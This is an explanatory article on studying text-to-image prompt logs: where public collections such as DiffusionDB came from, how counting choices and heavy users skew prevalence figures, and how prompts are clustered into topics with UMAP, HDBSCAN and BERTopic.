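# Prompt logs as evidence of how people use and misuse image models

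## What prompt logs are and where the public ones come from

An image model is a computer program that makes pictures from a user's description. A user types, say, "a lighthouse in a storm, oil painting", and seconds later the program returns one or more images that roughly match it. The description is called a prompt, as is any other text that tells the model what to make or change. DALL-E 2 from OpenAI, Midjourney from the company of the same name, and Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released, brought this way of making images to a mass public in 2022.

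A prompt log is a stored collection of prompts. Researchers study these logs to find out what people want from image models and how often they want something harmful. Logs record what people typed, whereas survey answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

### What one request contains

Stable Diffusion and most of its contemporaries are diffusion models. A text encoder turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The model then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the embedding, until a picture is left. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture on each run unless the user fixes the seed, the number from which the program generates the noise. Users can also set the number of steps, the size of the image and how closely it follows the prompt.

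So there is more to a request than a sentence, and a log may hold any of the following:

- the text of the prompt
- a name or code for the user
- the time of the request
- the settings, including the seed and the version of the model
- the resulting image, or a link to it
- a picture the user supplied
- what happened afterwards, such as a filter's verdict, a rating, or the user's choice of one image to enlarge

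In image editing, the user supplies a picture and asks for a change to it. A prompt for a new image usually describes the whole scene, but an editing prompt may be as short as "make the sky darker". Without the picture, an analyst cannot know whether that prompt concerned a holiday snapshot or an advertisement, or whether the picture showed a real person.

Whether a prompt leaves a record for others to study depends on where the model runs. Midjourney and DALL-E 2 run on their companies' computers, so each company receives its users' prompts and can keep them in a provider log. Stable Diffusion can also run on a private machine, because Stability AI published the model itself. In that case, no company receives the prompt and no researcher can collect it later. A community log is a record that outsiders gather from a place where users' prompts or images are public, such as a chat server, a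 gallery or a social network. Nearly everything researchers knew about image prompts in the first years came from community logs.

### A method taken over from search engines

Researchers were analyzing search logs in the same way before image models existed. At a conference panel in 1997, Doug Cutting of Excite, then a major web search service, offered researchers a set of its users' queries. Jansen, Spink and Saracevic (2000), in *Real life, real users, and real needs*, analyzed the set, which contained 51,473 queries by 18,113 people. Each record gave the time of day, an anonymous user code and the query exactly as typed. With these, the researchers could put each person's queries in order and study how many they made, how they reworded them, how many words each query contained (2.21 on average) and how many pages of results they looked at.

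The log also showed the limits of such counting. Fifty-eight percent of users never went past the first page of results, but Jansen and colleagues pointed out that the log alone could not show whether they had found what they wanted or given up. It recorded when people had searched and for what, but nothing about the people or what they did with the results.

In *Analysis of a Very Large Web Search Engine Query Log*, Silverstein, Marais and colleagues studied 993 million requests that the search engine AltaVista received over 43 days in the summer of 1998. They used first-order analysis to count single items, such as words or whole queries, and second-order analysis to count pairs, such as two words that appear in the same query more often than chance would suggest. To divide the log into sessions, each meant to be a run of queries in which one person pursues one need, they started a new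 session whenever a user had been silent for more than five minutes. The second most frequent query, "applet", came almost entirely from a robot.

The nearest forerunner of prompt research is Goodrum and Spink's *Image searching on the Excite Web search engine* (2001). Excite had no image search at the time, so users who wanted pictures had to say so in the query, with phrases like "photos of bears". Goodrum and Spink took 1,025,908 queries and kept those that contained at least one of 28 words or file extensions connected with images and video, which left 33,149 queries by 9,855 users. They did not claim that the list was complete, and the study missed anyone who typed only "bears" when they wanted a photograph.

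*A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) explicitly models the study of prompt logs on the study of search-engine query logs. The prompt corresponds to the query, the generation system to the search engine, and the image to the web page. Earlier work on prompts had mostly relied on experiments or small numbers of separate prompts, which reveal little about how ordinary users try things out over time. Query-log research already had methods for studying this by analysing words, word pairs, sessions and users. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect in one respect, because an image model makes a new picture each time instead of finding an existing page. Someone who sends the same prompt thirty times may therefore be exploring, though it would be odd to repeat a search query that way.

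Image researchers could not copy the way search researchers got their data. Search logs came from the companies that owned them, and those companies seldom released them. *The Archive Query Log* (Reimer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature and listed 31 private query logs and 14 public ones. It gives two reasons for the secrecy. A long enough series of queries can identify a person and expose their health or state of mind, and the logs are valuable business property. The standard warning is AOL's 2006 release of three months of searches by some 650,000 users (about 20 million queries according to Time magazine, 36 million according to the table in *The Archive Query Log*). AOL had replaced each user name with a random number, but readers could still identify some of the people by looking at everything searched under one number. AOL withdrew the data and apologized.

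### The Discord collections of 2022

Many image prompts became public as a side effect of how Midjourney and Stability AI gave early users access to their models. Both used a bot on Discord, a chat service where communities run "servers" divided into channels. A user typed a command and a prompt in a channel, the bot posted the pictures underneath, and everyone else in the channel could see both. Anyone with access to the channel could therefore copy much of what would otherwise have stayed in the company's private logs.

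The crawl of Midjourney's server came first and covers June 20 to July 17, 2022. People with no tie to the company copied about 250,000 records from ten general-purpose channels. Midjourney had begun testing on an invite-only server that spring, according to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, so the people in the crawl were probably early users. The collectors copied messages as they stood at the time, so anything that Midjourney had already blocked or someone had deleted would be missing.

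DiffusionDB is the largest of the early collections, and most later work relies on it. Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2023) built it by exporting the channels on the official Stable Diffusion server where users could command a bot to run the model. The messages date from August 2022. The team downloaded them between October 18 and 24 and published the collection on October 25. Where the bot had combined several pictures into one grid, they split it and gave each picture its own record. The collection contains 14 million images and 1.8 million unique prompts.

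Access limits, server rules and a filter shaped what that collection contains. Users had to be on the server, in the channels where people could try Stable Diffusion before its public release. Wang and colleagues suppose that these were enthusiasts, many with experience of other image models. The server's rules forbade illegal, hateful and NSFW images ("not safe for work", here sexual and violent content), as well as prompts with personal information, and moderators removed messages that broke the rules. The model also had a filter that blurred any image it classed as NSFW. Some NSFW images got past both the filter and the moderators. The team kept them and gave every prompt and image a score for how likely it was to be NSFW, so that other researchers could set their own cutoff. The team also kept the blurred images, marked with a special score. The download came about two months after the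 requests, so it missed any messages deleted by then.

Wang and colleagues did not ask users for permission or notify them of the collection. Users had accepted server terms that put their images in the public domain, which Wang and colleagues treat as implied consent. The collection had no ethics review, but people could use a form to have their images removed. Each user name was replaced with a hash, a fixed string of characters computed from the name. A hash hides the name but still links all of one person's prompts, and the same kind of link allowed people to be identified in AOL's logs despite the random numbers that replaced their names. Privacy therefore depends a good deal on the rule against personal information in prompts and on the moderators who enforced it.

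Simulacra Aesthetic Captions had a different aim, which was to collect human judgments of beauty to train programs that steer image models toward pictures people like. The prompts were collected along with those judgments. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that the set has over 238,000 images from more than 40,000 prompts, with over 176,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. Here too a Discord bot collected the data, but each user agreed to release prompts, images and ratings into the public domain. According to JD-P's installation notes in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, the bot's operator supplies a list of banned words and a list of channels where the bot may work, so the operator decided what people could ask for and where.

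LAION, a non-profit that assembles image collections for training models, soon used the ratings to help train a program that scores pictures for beauty. The bot's developer acknowledges that most of the votes came from a narrow group of educated people in rich democracies (Caldas Vianna, 2023, *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*).

### Images without their prompts

TWIGMA, the fourth of the early collections, instead gathers images that people chose to share. Chen and Zou started with hashtags that Twitter users commonly put on AI-generated pictures, looked for other hashtags that appeared alongside them, and judged each candidate by the first 20 tweets it returned. They ended with 19 hashtags, some general (#aiart) and some tied to one model (#midjourney). They then used Twitter's official API to collect tweets from January 1, 2021 to March 31, 2023 that had at least one of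 these hashtags. That gave roughly 2.2 million tweets, of which about 1.3 million still had a photo to download in April 2023. Removing duplicates left 805,650 images from 623,707 tweets.

The criteria for inclusion are almost the opposite of DiffusionDB's. The pictures could come from any model, they span 27 months instead of one, and no single server's code of conduct applied to them. The collection procedure doesn't remove sexual or violent images. But users had to like a picture enough to post it publicly under a recognizable tag, so failed attempts and pictures meant for private use are absent. The collection also includes some ordinary photographs and screenshots of models' websites, because people sometimes give them the same tags.

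TWIGMA is also not strictly a prompt log. Some people paste their prompt into the tweet, but many tweets are chat or sales talk, so Chen and Zou used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to write a caption for each image. These captions describe the image the model produced, which can differ from what the user asked for.

The four collections therefore support different kinds of analysis, depending on the fields that Wang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues and Chen and Zou describe:

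| Collection | Text | User | Time | Image and extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney crawl | Prompt as typed | User name and ID | Yes | Link to the image |
| DiffusionDB | Prompt as typed | Hash of the user name | Yes | Image, seed and other settings, NSFW scores |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | Prompt as typed | None | None | Image, ratings |
| TWIGMA | Tweet and machine-written caption | Reached through Twitter IDs | Date of posting | Image, number of likes |

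Simulacra Aesthetic Captions has no user identifiers or timestamps, so researchers cannot reconstruct sessions or tell how many people wrote the prompts.

### What researchers have added since

The models, their users and the ways people access the models have changed several times since 2022. Research still builds on the 2022 collections because they are large, free to download and well documented, and because later studies use them for comparison.

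Some newer prompt logs come from websites that researchers built to collect them. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) used a web application where people generate images and choose the one they prefer. It reports 66,798 prompts from 6,394 users, counted after the researchers removed prompts with NSFW phrases and the contributions of banned users. All of the users gave explicit consent. The dataset in *Tailored Visions* (2023) also comes from a public site that the researchers ran. It has 300,237 image-and-prompt pairs from 3,115 users, each of whom made at least 18 images from at least 12 different prompts. That threshold suits research on personal taste but excludes people who used the site only a few times.

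McCormack, Llano Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) also crawled Midjourney's public Discord channels and posted more than 500,000 unique prompts, each with a numeric user code, the time and an image link. They added a separate set of prompts whose images users had chosen to enlarge, which gives some hint of the results people were happy with.

Other researchers used Civitai, a site where people share image models along with pictures and prompts, and the requests that users of the social network X made publicly to its chatbot Grok in the winter of 2025–26. In November 2026 Google published a study of image requests to its Gemini models, the only one of these studies to use a provider's log.

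### From requests to claims

A statement such as "two percent of image requests are for logos" depends on which requests were recorded, what unit was counted, how the units were labeled, and how the claim was drawn from the labels. Each step can go wrong separately.

Nobody has a complete list of the requests people typed into image models in any period, because each company holds only its own share and requests made on private machines aren't reported to anyone. The recorded requests are the ones that ended up in a log. Selection is whatever makes some requests more likely than others to be recorded, and it includes the invitations, server rules, banned words and hashtags described above.

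Next, the analyst has to choose a unit of analysis, which is the thing to count. DiffusionDB contains 14 million images and 1.8 million unique prompts. If the analyst counts images, a prompt that someone ran two hundred times has two hundred times the weight of a prompt run once. If the analyst counts unique prompts, the two have equal weight. The share of logos can therefore differ between the two counts even if both are correct.

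Then each unit needs a label. A person, a word list or a trained program (a classifier) decides whether it is a request for a logo. Prevalence is the true share of requests, images or users that have a given property. Precision is the share of the items a classifier flags that have the property. Recall is the share of the items with the property that the classifier flags. If 20 of 1,000 requests are for logos, and a classifier flags 30 requests, 15 of them correctly, then prevalence is 2 percent, precision is 50 percent and recall is 75 percent. Reporting the flagged share, 3 percent, as the prevalence would overstate it by half.

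The last step is the claim, and its wording determines how much the earlier steps have to support. The claim "Two percent of the unique prompts on the Stable Diffusion server in August 2022 asked for a logo" depends on little more than accurate labels. "Two percent of what people make with AI is logos" also depends on the server being representative of AI use elsewhere, and on the people who typed those prompts getting a logo and having a use for it.

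## Counting images, prompts, sessions and users

The most popular prompt in DiffusionDB depends on whether one counts submissions or users. The most frequently submitted prompt names the sculptor Lynda Benglis, and one person on the Stable Diffusion server submitted it 1,010 times in August 2022. The prompt with the most users is "dream", which 133 people submitted a total of 149 times. These counts come from Xie and colleagues, who analyzed the Midjourney crawl, DiffusionDB and Simulacra Aesthetic Captions.

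| Prompt in DiffusionDB | Submissions | Rank by submissions | Users | Rank by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming Lynda Benglis | 1,010 | 1 | 1 | tied for last |
| "cat" | 174 | 8 | 69 | 5 |
| "test" | 152 | 12 | 86 | 4 |
| "dream" | 149 | 13 | 133 | 1 |

Thirteen of the twenty most submitted prompts came from only one or two people, whereas the most frequent web search queries tend to be short ones that many people enter.

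### From images to submissions

Because DiffusionDB has one record per image, Xie and colleagues merged records with the same prompt, time and user into one submission. They counted a prompt again if the user resubmitted it later. This reduced 14 million images to 2,208,019 submissions, which contain 1,817,721 different prompts. (Wang and colleagues count 1,819,808, probably because they cleaned the text slightly differently.) The 250,000 Midjourney records became 145,074 submissions and 122,905 different prompts. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions has no user codes or times, so Xie and colleagues could only keep each different prompt once, which left 34,190.

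The merging may have removed a few real repeats. The DiffusionDB timestamp that Xie and colleagues give as an example falls on a whole minute. If all the timestamps do, two identical submissions within the same minute would count as one.

### Words and word pairs

Xie and colleagues split prompts into terms, which can be words, punctuation marks or the settings that Midjourney users type after their text. Prompts have a mean of 27.16 terms in the Midjourney crawl and 30.34 in DiffusionDB, with medians of 20 and 26. For web search, they cite a mean of about 2.35 terms per query, which Silverstein and colleagues found for AltaVista. The AltaVista study counted a quoted phrase as one term, while Xie and colleagues count every comma, so comparing these means somewhat overstates the gap, though it is still very large.

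Apart from commas and words like "of", the most common terms in DiffusionDB include "detailed", in 653,587 prompts, and "artstation", the name of a website where artists show their work, in 484,898. Xie and colleagues describe these as numbers of prompts, which could mean all submissions or only distinct prompts. "Detailed" appears in 30 percent of prompts if every submission is counted, and 36 percent if repeats are excluded.

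Of the 50 most frequent terms, 25 describe the form of the picture (such as "painting"), nine its subject and three the user's intent. Few subject words reach the top of the list because subjects vary widely, whereas people who want an oil painting type "oil painting". The counts therefore don't show that users care more about form than subject.

For pairs of terms they used the chi-squared measure, which compares how often two terms appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts contain "oil", 200 contain "painting" and 40 contain both. If the words were unrelated, one would expect 50 × 200 / 1,000 = 10 prompts with both. The analyst takes the difference between the observed and expected numbers, squares it and divides by the expected number, then does the same for prompts with only "oil", only "painting" and neither:

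χ² = (40 − 10)²/10 + (10 − 40)²/40 + (160 − 190)²/190 + (790 − 760)²/760 ≈ 118

Silverstein and colleagues note that χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time for unrelated terms. They also note that χ² equals n × r², where n is the number of items and r is the correlation between the two terms. If every prompt produced ten images and the analyst counted images instead of prompts, χ² would rise to about 1,184, even though the prompts and the correlation would be the same.

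The scores that Xie and colleagues print all lie between 0 and 1, so they are probably r² rather than χ². The top three pairs in DiffusionDB are the names Donald Trump (0.345), Emma Watson (0.321) and Joe Biden (0.283). A high score means that two words tend to appear together, which can be true even of a name that few people typed. One busy user may be enough to produce a high score. Silverstein and colleagues suspected that a few people repeatedly reworking the same search had produced the odd link between "IBM video" and "highlander newsgroups" in AltaVista's log.

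The unit matters in the same way when Xie and colleagues compare prompts with a million captions from LAION-400M, one of LAION's training collections. The captions contain 25.94 percent of the terms in the Midjourney crawl, 43.17 percent of those in DiffusionDB and 80.56 percent of those in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions. These must be shares of distinct terms, each counted once, because common words would push a share of all typed words much higher. A misspelling that one person typed once therefore lowers the figure as much as an everyday word that the captions lack.

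They also used the ratings in Simulacra Aesthetic Captions to study which prompts produced highly rated images. Longer prompts tended to get better ratings, but the correlation was 0.197, so length accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in ratings. Most of the terms with the highest average ratings were artists' names.

### Sessions and edits

To study how people work on a picture over time, Xie and colleagues divided each user's prompts into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than 30 minutes. The median session has 4 prompts in the Midjourney crawl and 5 in DiffusionDB. The means, 10.19 and 13.71, are much higher because some sessions are very long. In AltaVista's search log, sessions averaged 2.02 queries, and 77.6 percent had only one.

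AltaVista's limit, however, was five minutes. Someone who sends a prompt every ten minutes for an hour has one long session under the 30-minute rule and several single-prompt sessions under the five-minute rule. The shorter limit probably explains only part of the gap, since an earlier study of Excite searches found just 2.8 queries per session, and Silverstein and colleagues believe that study had no time limit. Dividing the prompt logs into sessions by the five-minute rule would test this directly.

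Any time limit is also a rough guide to what a person was doing, because people can work on a logo and a birthday card in the same half hour, or return to an unfinished picture after lunch.

Xie and colleagues measured the edit distance between consecutive prompts in a session, which is the number of terms a user would have to add, delete or replace to turn one into the next. Going from "a red fox in snow" to "a blue fox in deep snow" has a distance of 2, for one replacement and one addition. The median was 3 terms for Midjourney and 5 for DiffusionDB. They call this astonishingly more than in web search, but a two-word query has few terms to change. Relative to length, image users seem to edit more cautiously. A change of 5 terms leaves most of a 26-term prompt intact, whereas 35.2 percent of the changes to AltaVista queries replaced the whole query.

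### The "exploratory" request

Search researchers usually distinguish three kinds of query. People use navigational queries to reach a known site, informational ones to find content, and transactional ones to get something done, such as booking a flight. Xie and colleagues find almost no navigational prompts, because a model rarely returns the same picture twice. They count most prompts as informational, since the user has a particular image in mind, and suggest that prompts for recurring jobs, such as movie posters, could be called transactional. They add a fourth kind, the exploratory prompt, where the user has only a vague idea and wants to see several possibilities.

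When users replaced a single term between successive prompts, they changed "man" to "woman" 216 times, "red" to "blue" 116 times and "cat" to "dog" 89 times. Xie and colleagues interpret such swaps between alternatives as exploration, and swaps for a closely related or corrected term as refinement. Some users also sent the same prompt more than a hundred times.

These numbers don't establish how common exploration is, though the idea is plausible. The swaps are a tiny part of more than two million submissions, and Xie and colleagues don't report what share of prompts or sessions were exploratory. A user who tries red and then blue may be comparing options or may simply have disliked the red. Someone who runs a prompt a hundred times may just want a picture in which the hands look right. Counting exploratory sessions also makes more sense than counting exploratory prompts, because the prompt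 "a red fox" looks the same whether or not the user tries a blue one next.

### How much comes from a few users

The 2,208,019 submissions in DiffusionDB came from 10,380 users, a mean of about 213 each. The median is 62, and the most active user sent 19,556. Even if that user was active every day in August, they averaged more than 630 submissions a day, or about one every two and a quarter minutes around the clock, which suggests that a script sent at least some of them.

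These figures limit how evenly the prompts can be spread across users. Half of the users sent 62 prompts or fewer, so together they sent at most 5,190 × 62, or about 322,000. That is under 15 percent of the total, so the more active half sent at least 85 percent. In the Midjourney crawl, with 1,665 users and a median of 12 prompts, the same calculation gives the more active half at least 93 percent. Any percentage of prompts from these logs therefore mainly describes what heavy users typed.

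### Images that name a politician

Wang and colleagues report that over 65,000 images in DiffusionDB came from prompts naming Donald Trump and over 48,000 from prompts naming Joe Biden. These counts don't show whether the prompts were misuse. The Trump images make up about 0.46 percent of the 14 million, or roughly one image in 215. The share of requests or users that named Trump could be different.

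The collection holds about 7.7 images per distinct prompt, so 65,000 images would correspond to about 8,400 distinct prompts. But 7.7 is an average over the whole collection, and users could choose how many images to request and run a prompt as often as they liked. The number of distinct Trump prompts could be far higher than 8,400 if people typically ran each one once for a single picture, or far lower if a few people ran their favorites hundreds of times.

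The number of people is even less certain. At the average of 6.3 images per submission, the most active user in DiffusionDB would have made about 124,000 images, nearly twice the 65,000 whose prompts name Trump. Those 65,000 could in principle come from one person or from thousands. DiffusionDB includes hashed user names, so anyone could download it and count the users. The two politicians' figures also can't be added together, because some prompts may name both.

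### Which count answers which question

Analysts have several ways to keep repetition and heavy users from dominating a result. Deduplication means keeping one copy of each item, such as one image per grid or one copy of each prompt. A per-user cap limits how many prompts each person can contribute, and the analyst usually draws them at random. For a one-user-one-vote share, the analyst calculates the percentage for each user and then averages those percentages.

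A hypothetical log contains 1,000 submissions from ten people. One person sent 910, half of which were logo requests that repeated the same five prompts. The other nine sent ten each, and only one of those 90 was for a logo. No other prompt appears more than once.

| Way of counting | Share for logos | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 45.6% | How much of the system's work is logos? |
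| Different prompts | 1.1% | How much of the variety in requests is logos? |
| At most 50 submissions per user | about 19% | What is the mix when nobody can dominate it? |
| Average of users' own shares | 6% | How much of the average user's activity is logos? |
| Users who asked at least once | 20% | How many of the users ever want a logo? |

All five figures are correct. The first is the useful one for a company planning its computing capacity, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how many people make logos.

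Each method also has a drawback. Deduplication hides how many people typed a prompt, and it misses near-copies, since changing one comma makes a new prompt. A cap of 50 is arbitrary, and a cap of 10 would give a different result. Averaging over users gives someone who tried the bot once as much weight as someone who used it daily. The share of users who ever asked for something grows with the length of the log, because people have more chances to ask. A user code identifies an account, which may not correspond to exactly one person.

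### Margins of error

The usual formula for a confidence interval assumes that observations are independent. If 2 percent of DiffusionDB's 2.2 million submissions were for logos, the formula would give a margin of about 0.02 percentage points either way. But someone who has asked for one logo is likely to ask for another, so 200 prompts from one person reveal much less about people in general than 200 prompts from 200 people.

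Survey researchers correct for this with the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes it to Kish and gives it as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of prompts per user and ρ measures how alike one user's prompts are on the trait being measured. If ρ is 0, a user's prompts are no more alike than prompts from different users, and no correction is needed. If ρ is 1, each user asks for logos either always or never, and the log provides only as many independent observations as it has users.

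With 213 prompts per user and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 212, or about 22. The 2.2 million submissions then carry as much information as about 100,000 independent ones, and the margin of error is 4.7 times as wide. These figures are still too optimistic, because the formula assumes that every user sent the same number. When users send different numbers, n̄ has to be the average number of submissions made by the sender of a randomly chosen submission. In DiffusionDB that average is at least 382, which raises the design effect to about 39 and makes the margin more than six times as wide.

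Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, addresses the same problem in language model tests, where many questions may be about the same passage. Miller calculates the standard error from the data, adding a term for how much scores within each group vary together. On one reading test, this made the standard error just over three times as large. In a prompt log, each user would be a group.

All of these corrections need a user code. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million Gemini conversations containing over 5.2 million prompts, but their data has "no information about users". They can report the share of conversations with a given feature, but they cannot tell whether a thousand similar conversations came from a thousand people or from a few who kept coming back.

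## Grouping prompts into topics by computer

Counting words treats "logo", "emblem" and "badge for my football team" as unrelated, though all three may be the same kind of request. Because 1.8 million prompts are too many to read, researchers use a program to group texts by similarity and then examine the groups. The analyst decides what counts as one text, turns each text into an embedding, compresses the embeddings, finds dense groups among them and names each group after its distinctive words.

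Seven invented prompts are enough to follow most of this by hand:

| No. | Prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | birthday card, watercolor, soft colors, white background |
| 2 | bakery logo, watercolor, soft colors, white background |
| 3 | theater poster, watercolor, soft colors, white background |
| 4 | birthday card, photorealistic, 8k, cinematic lighting |
| 5 | bakery logo, photorealistic, 8k, cinematic lighting |
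| 6 | theater poster, photorealistic, 8k, cinematic lighting |
| 7 | map of our village |

### From text to numbers

An analyst can group whole prompts to find similar requests. To find similar vocabulary, the analyst can instead split each prompt at the commas and group the resulting specifiers, which are fragments that each describe a single property, such as "watercolor".

A text encoder then computes the embeddings, and its training determines which texts count as similar. For their map of DiffusionDB, Wang and colleagues used the text encoder of CLIP, a model that learned to match words with images from 400 million captioned pictures. This encoder, which Stable Diffusion also uses to interpret prompts, turns each prompt into 768 numbers. *No Longer Trending on Artstation* (McCormack, Llano and colleagues, 2024) used MPNet, a model trained on language. Because CLIP was trained with images,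 it probably gives more weight than MPNet to how a picture should look.

Encoders also have a length limit. Stable Diffusion cuts prompts off after 75 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Wang and colleagues found a spike at exactly that length among DiffusionDB's prompts. Two long prompts that differ only after the cutoff get the same embedding, even if one ends "for a funeral program" and the other "for a video game". Those words didn't affect the image either, but they are still evidence of what the user wanted.

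A much cruder embedding is enough for the seven prompts. They contain ten different fragments, so each prompt gets a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for every fragment it contains and a 0 for the rest. The distance between two prompts is the number of places where their lists differ. Prompts 1 and 2 are 2 apart. Prompts 1 and 4 are both birthday cards, but they are 6 apart because each has three style fragments that the other lacks. Prompt 7 is 5 away from each of the others.

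### Compressing the embeddings

Distances between texts become less useful when each text is represented by hundreds of numbers, or dimensions. In *BERTopic*, which describes a widely used program for finding topics, Grootendorst (2022) explains that as the number of dimensions grows, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbor approaches the distance to its farthest one. Dense and empty regions are then hard to tell apart.

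The usual remedy is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). It links each point to its nearest neighbors, with stronger links to closer ones, and then arranges the points in fewer dimensions while preserving the links as well as possible. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to song prompts in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* and described what its settings do. The number of neighbors sets the balance between local detail and the broad layout. The minimum distance controls how tightly UMAP packs similar points, and if it is too low, the next step can produce too many groups.

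Reducing 768 dimensions to two must distort some distances, just as a flat map of the world does. Close neighbors mostly stay close, but the size of the gap between two distant groups may mean little. Casini et al. and McCormack et al. therefore cluster in five dimensions and use two only for the picture, so two dots that touch in the picture can belong to different groups.

### Finding dense groups

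HDBSCAN (hierarchical density-based spatial clustering) looks for places where points are crowded together with emptier space around them. The analyst doesn't have to say in advance how many groups there are. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, describe the method through a modified distance, the mutual reachability distance:

d_mreach(a, b) = max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b))

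Here a and b are two different texts, and d(a, b) is the ordinary distance between them. The core distance, core(a), is the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbor, where the analyst chooses k. It is smaller where texts are closer together. Two texts in the same dense group usually keep their ordinary distance, while an isolated text ends up at least its own core distance away from every other text. Without this adjustment, a few stray texts between two groups could cause the program to merge them.

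With k = 2, each of the first six prompts has two neighbors at distance 2, so its core distance is 2. The core distance of prompt 7 is 5. The mutual reachability distance is 2 between any two prompts in the same trio, whether watercolor or photorealistic. It is 6 or 8 between prompts in different trios, and 5 between prompt 7 and any other prompt.

The program then builds a hierarchy, as if gradually lowering a distance limit from a high value and linking any two points within that limit. At a limit of 5, all seven prompts are connected through prompt 7. Just below 5, they split into the two trios and prompt 7 alone. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size, here 3, so prompt 7 doesn't count as a cluster and drops out. The trios last until the limit falls below 2.

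HDBSCAN chooses among the levels of this hierarchy by calculating a stability score for each cluster. The score is the sum, over all members, of 1/(limit at which the member leaves the cluster) − 1/(limit at which the cluster forms). Each trio scores 3 × (1/2 − 1/5) = 0.9, so the two together score 1.8. The group of all seven exists from an unlimited distance down to 5, so it scores 7 × (1/5 − 0) = 1.4. HDBSCAN picks the non-overlapping clusters with the highest total, so it keeps the trios.

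The result is one cluster for watercolor and one for photorealism. The two birthday card prompts are in different clusters, and the only prompt without style words is in neither.

### What happens to the leftovers

HDBSCAN labels points like prompt 7 as noise, which McInnes and Healy regard as an advantage. They distinguish clustering, which finds natural groups and may leave points out, from partitioning, which forces every point into a group even where no clear groups exist. Grootendorst expects that leaving out unrelated texts also makes the topics easier to describe.

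HDBSCAN can leave some prompts out of every cluster as noise, which complicates any statement about topic shares. If it puts 140 of 1,000 prompts in a fantasy cluster and leaves 300 as noise, fantasy is 14 percent of all prompts or 20 percent of the clustered ones, and some of the 300 may be fantasy as well. Analysts can assign each unclustered prompt to its nearest cluster, which makes the shares add up to 100 percent but puts some prompts where they don't belong.

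Noise matters even more when the aim is to find misuse. A kind of request that appears fewer times than the minimum cluster size cannot form a topic of its own, however serious it is. A harmful request phrased in many different ways may also be too scattered to form one. Finding no cluster that looks like misuse is therefore weak evidence that the log contains none.

### Naming the groups

A cluster starts out as a list of texts without a name. BERTopic joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and gives each word a weight:

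W = tf × log(1 + A/f)

The term frequency tf is how often the word occurs in this cluster, f is how often it occurs across all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. A word gets a high weight if it is common in this cluster and uncommon elsewhere.

In the example, each fragment can be treated as a word. Each trio contains 12 fragments, so A is 12. "Watercolor" occurs three times in the first trio and nowhere else, so its weight is 3 × log(1 + 12/3), or about 4.8 with natural logarithms. "Birthday card" occurs once in each trio, so its weight is 1 × log(1 + 12/2), or about 1.9. The top three terms are "watercolor", "soft colors" and "white background". The cluster names alone don't show that all six people wanted a card, a logo or a poster.

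Real embeddings are subtler than this, but real prompts have the same imbalance. The most frequent terms in DiffusionDB describe a picture's form far more often than its subject.

Splitting the prompts into specifiers doesn't solve the problem. "Birthday card" and "theater poster" might then be grouped as printed things, but the analyst would have to go back to the prompts to see which style went with which purpose. Analysts also usually drop rare specifiers before clustering. In the example, each style fragment occurs three times and each purpose twice, so a minimum of three occurrences would remove every purpose and keep every style.

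### The DiffusionDB map

Wang and colleagues used UMAP to place the CLIP embeddings of all 1.8 million distinct prompts on a plane, then drew contour lines around the dense areas and laid a grid over the result. A program picked the four most distinctive words for each tile of the grid. People then found the topics by looking at the map, so the prompts were not clustered in the strict sense.

Two large regions stand out, one for art and one for photography. The photography region has two parts, one with objects and other non-human subjects and one with celebrities. Many of the small clusters away from the center feature artists' names.

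Wang and colleagues infer from the distance between the two regions that art and photography prompts typically differ in meaning. They may well be right, but the map is poor evidence because they tried various settings and chose 60 neighbors and a minimum distance of 0.1 so that prompts would be "more spread out". Measuring the distances between prompts using the original 768 numbers would test the claim.

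Wang and colleagues also placed two million of the generated images on the same map. A cluster of movie prompts had no counterpart among the images, which instead had a cluster of portraits. *WizMap* (2023), which presents a tool for browsing such maps, uses 3.6 million CLIP embeddings of prompts and images and reports a similar result, with a thinner movie cluster and a dense art portrait cluster. Wang and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion was bad at realistic faces, so pictures meant to look like film stills came out closer to paintings. Part of the difference could also come from CLIP, which tends to put texts and pictures in somewhat separate regions even when they match.

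### Topics made from specifiers

In *Examining the Text-to-Image Community of Practice*, Sanchez (2023) applied the procedure to the specifiers in DiffusionDB. The main goal, according to McCormack and colleagues, was an interactive tool to help people write prompts. Sanchez used the topics to develop a set of categories, then trained a classifier on hand-labeled examples to find those categories in new prompts. The classifier's documentation, *en_ner_prompting*, lists 16 labels, one for the subject of the picture and 15 for things like medium, light, color, artist, era and emotion. None covers what the picture will be used for. The classifier's recall is 72 percent and its precision is 74 percent, so about a quarter of the fragments it labels get the wrong label.

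McCormack and colleagues followed Sanchez's approach but used newer data. They say their study covers over 3 million prompts from DiffusionDB, the 2022 Midjourney crawl and their own 2023 Midjourney collection, although the cleaned prompts in their table add up to about 2.6 million. The topics come only from the 2023 collection. It contains 512,634 different specifiers, and McCormack and colleagues clustered only the 1,700 (about one in 300) that occur at least 100 times.

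This gave 40 topics. The five most common were resolution, realism, mood, detail and lighting, which together account for about a third of the specifiers. Several others concern photography, including aperture and shutter speed, perhaps because users wanted effects such as a blurred background. McCormack and colleagues acknowledge that some outliers ended up in the wrong clusters.

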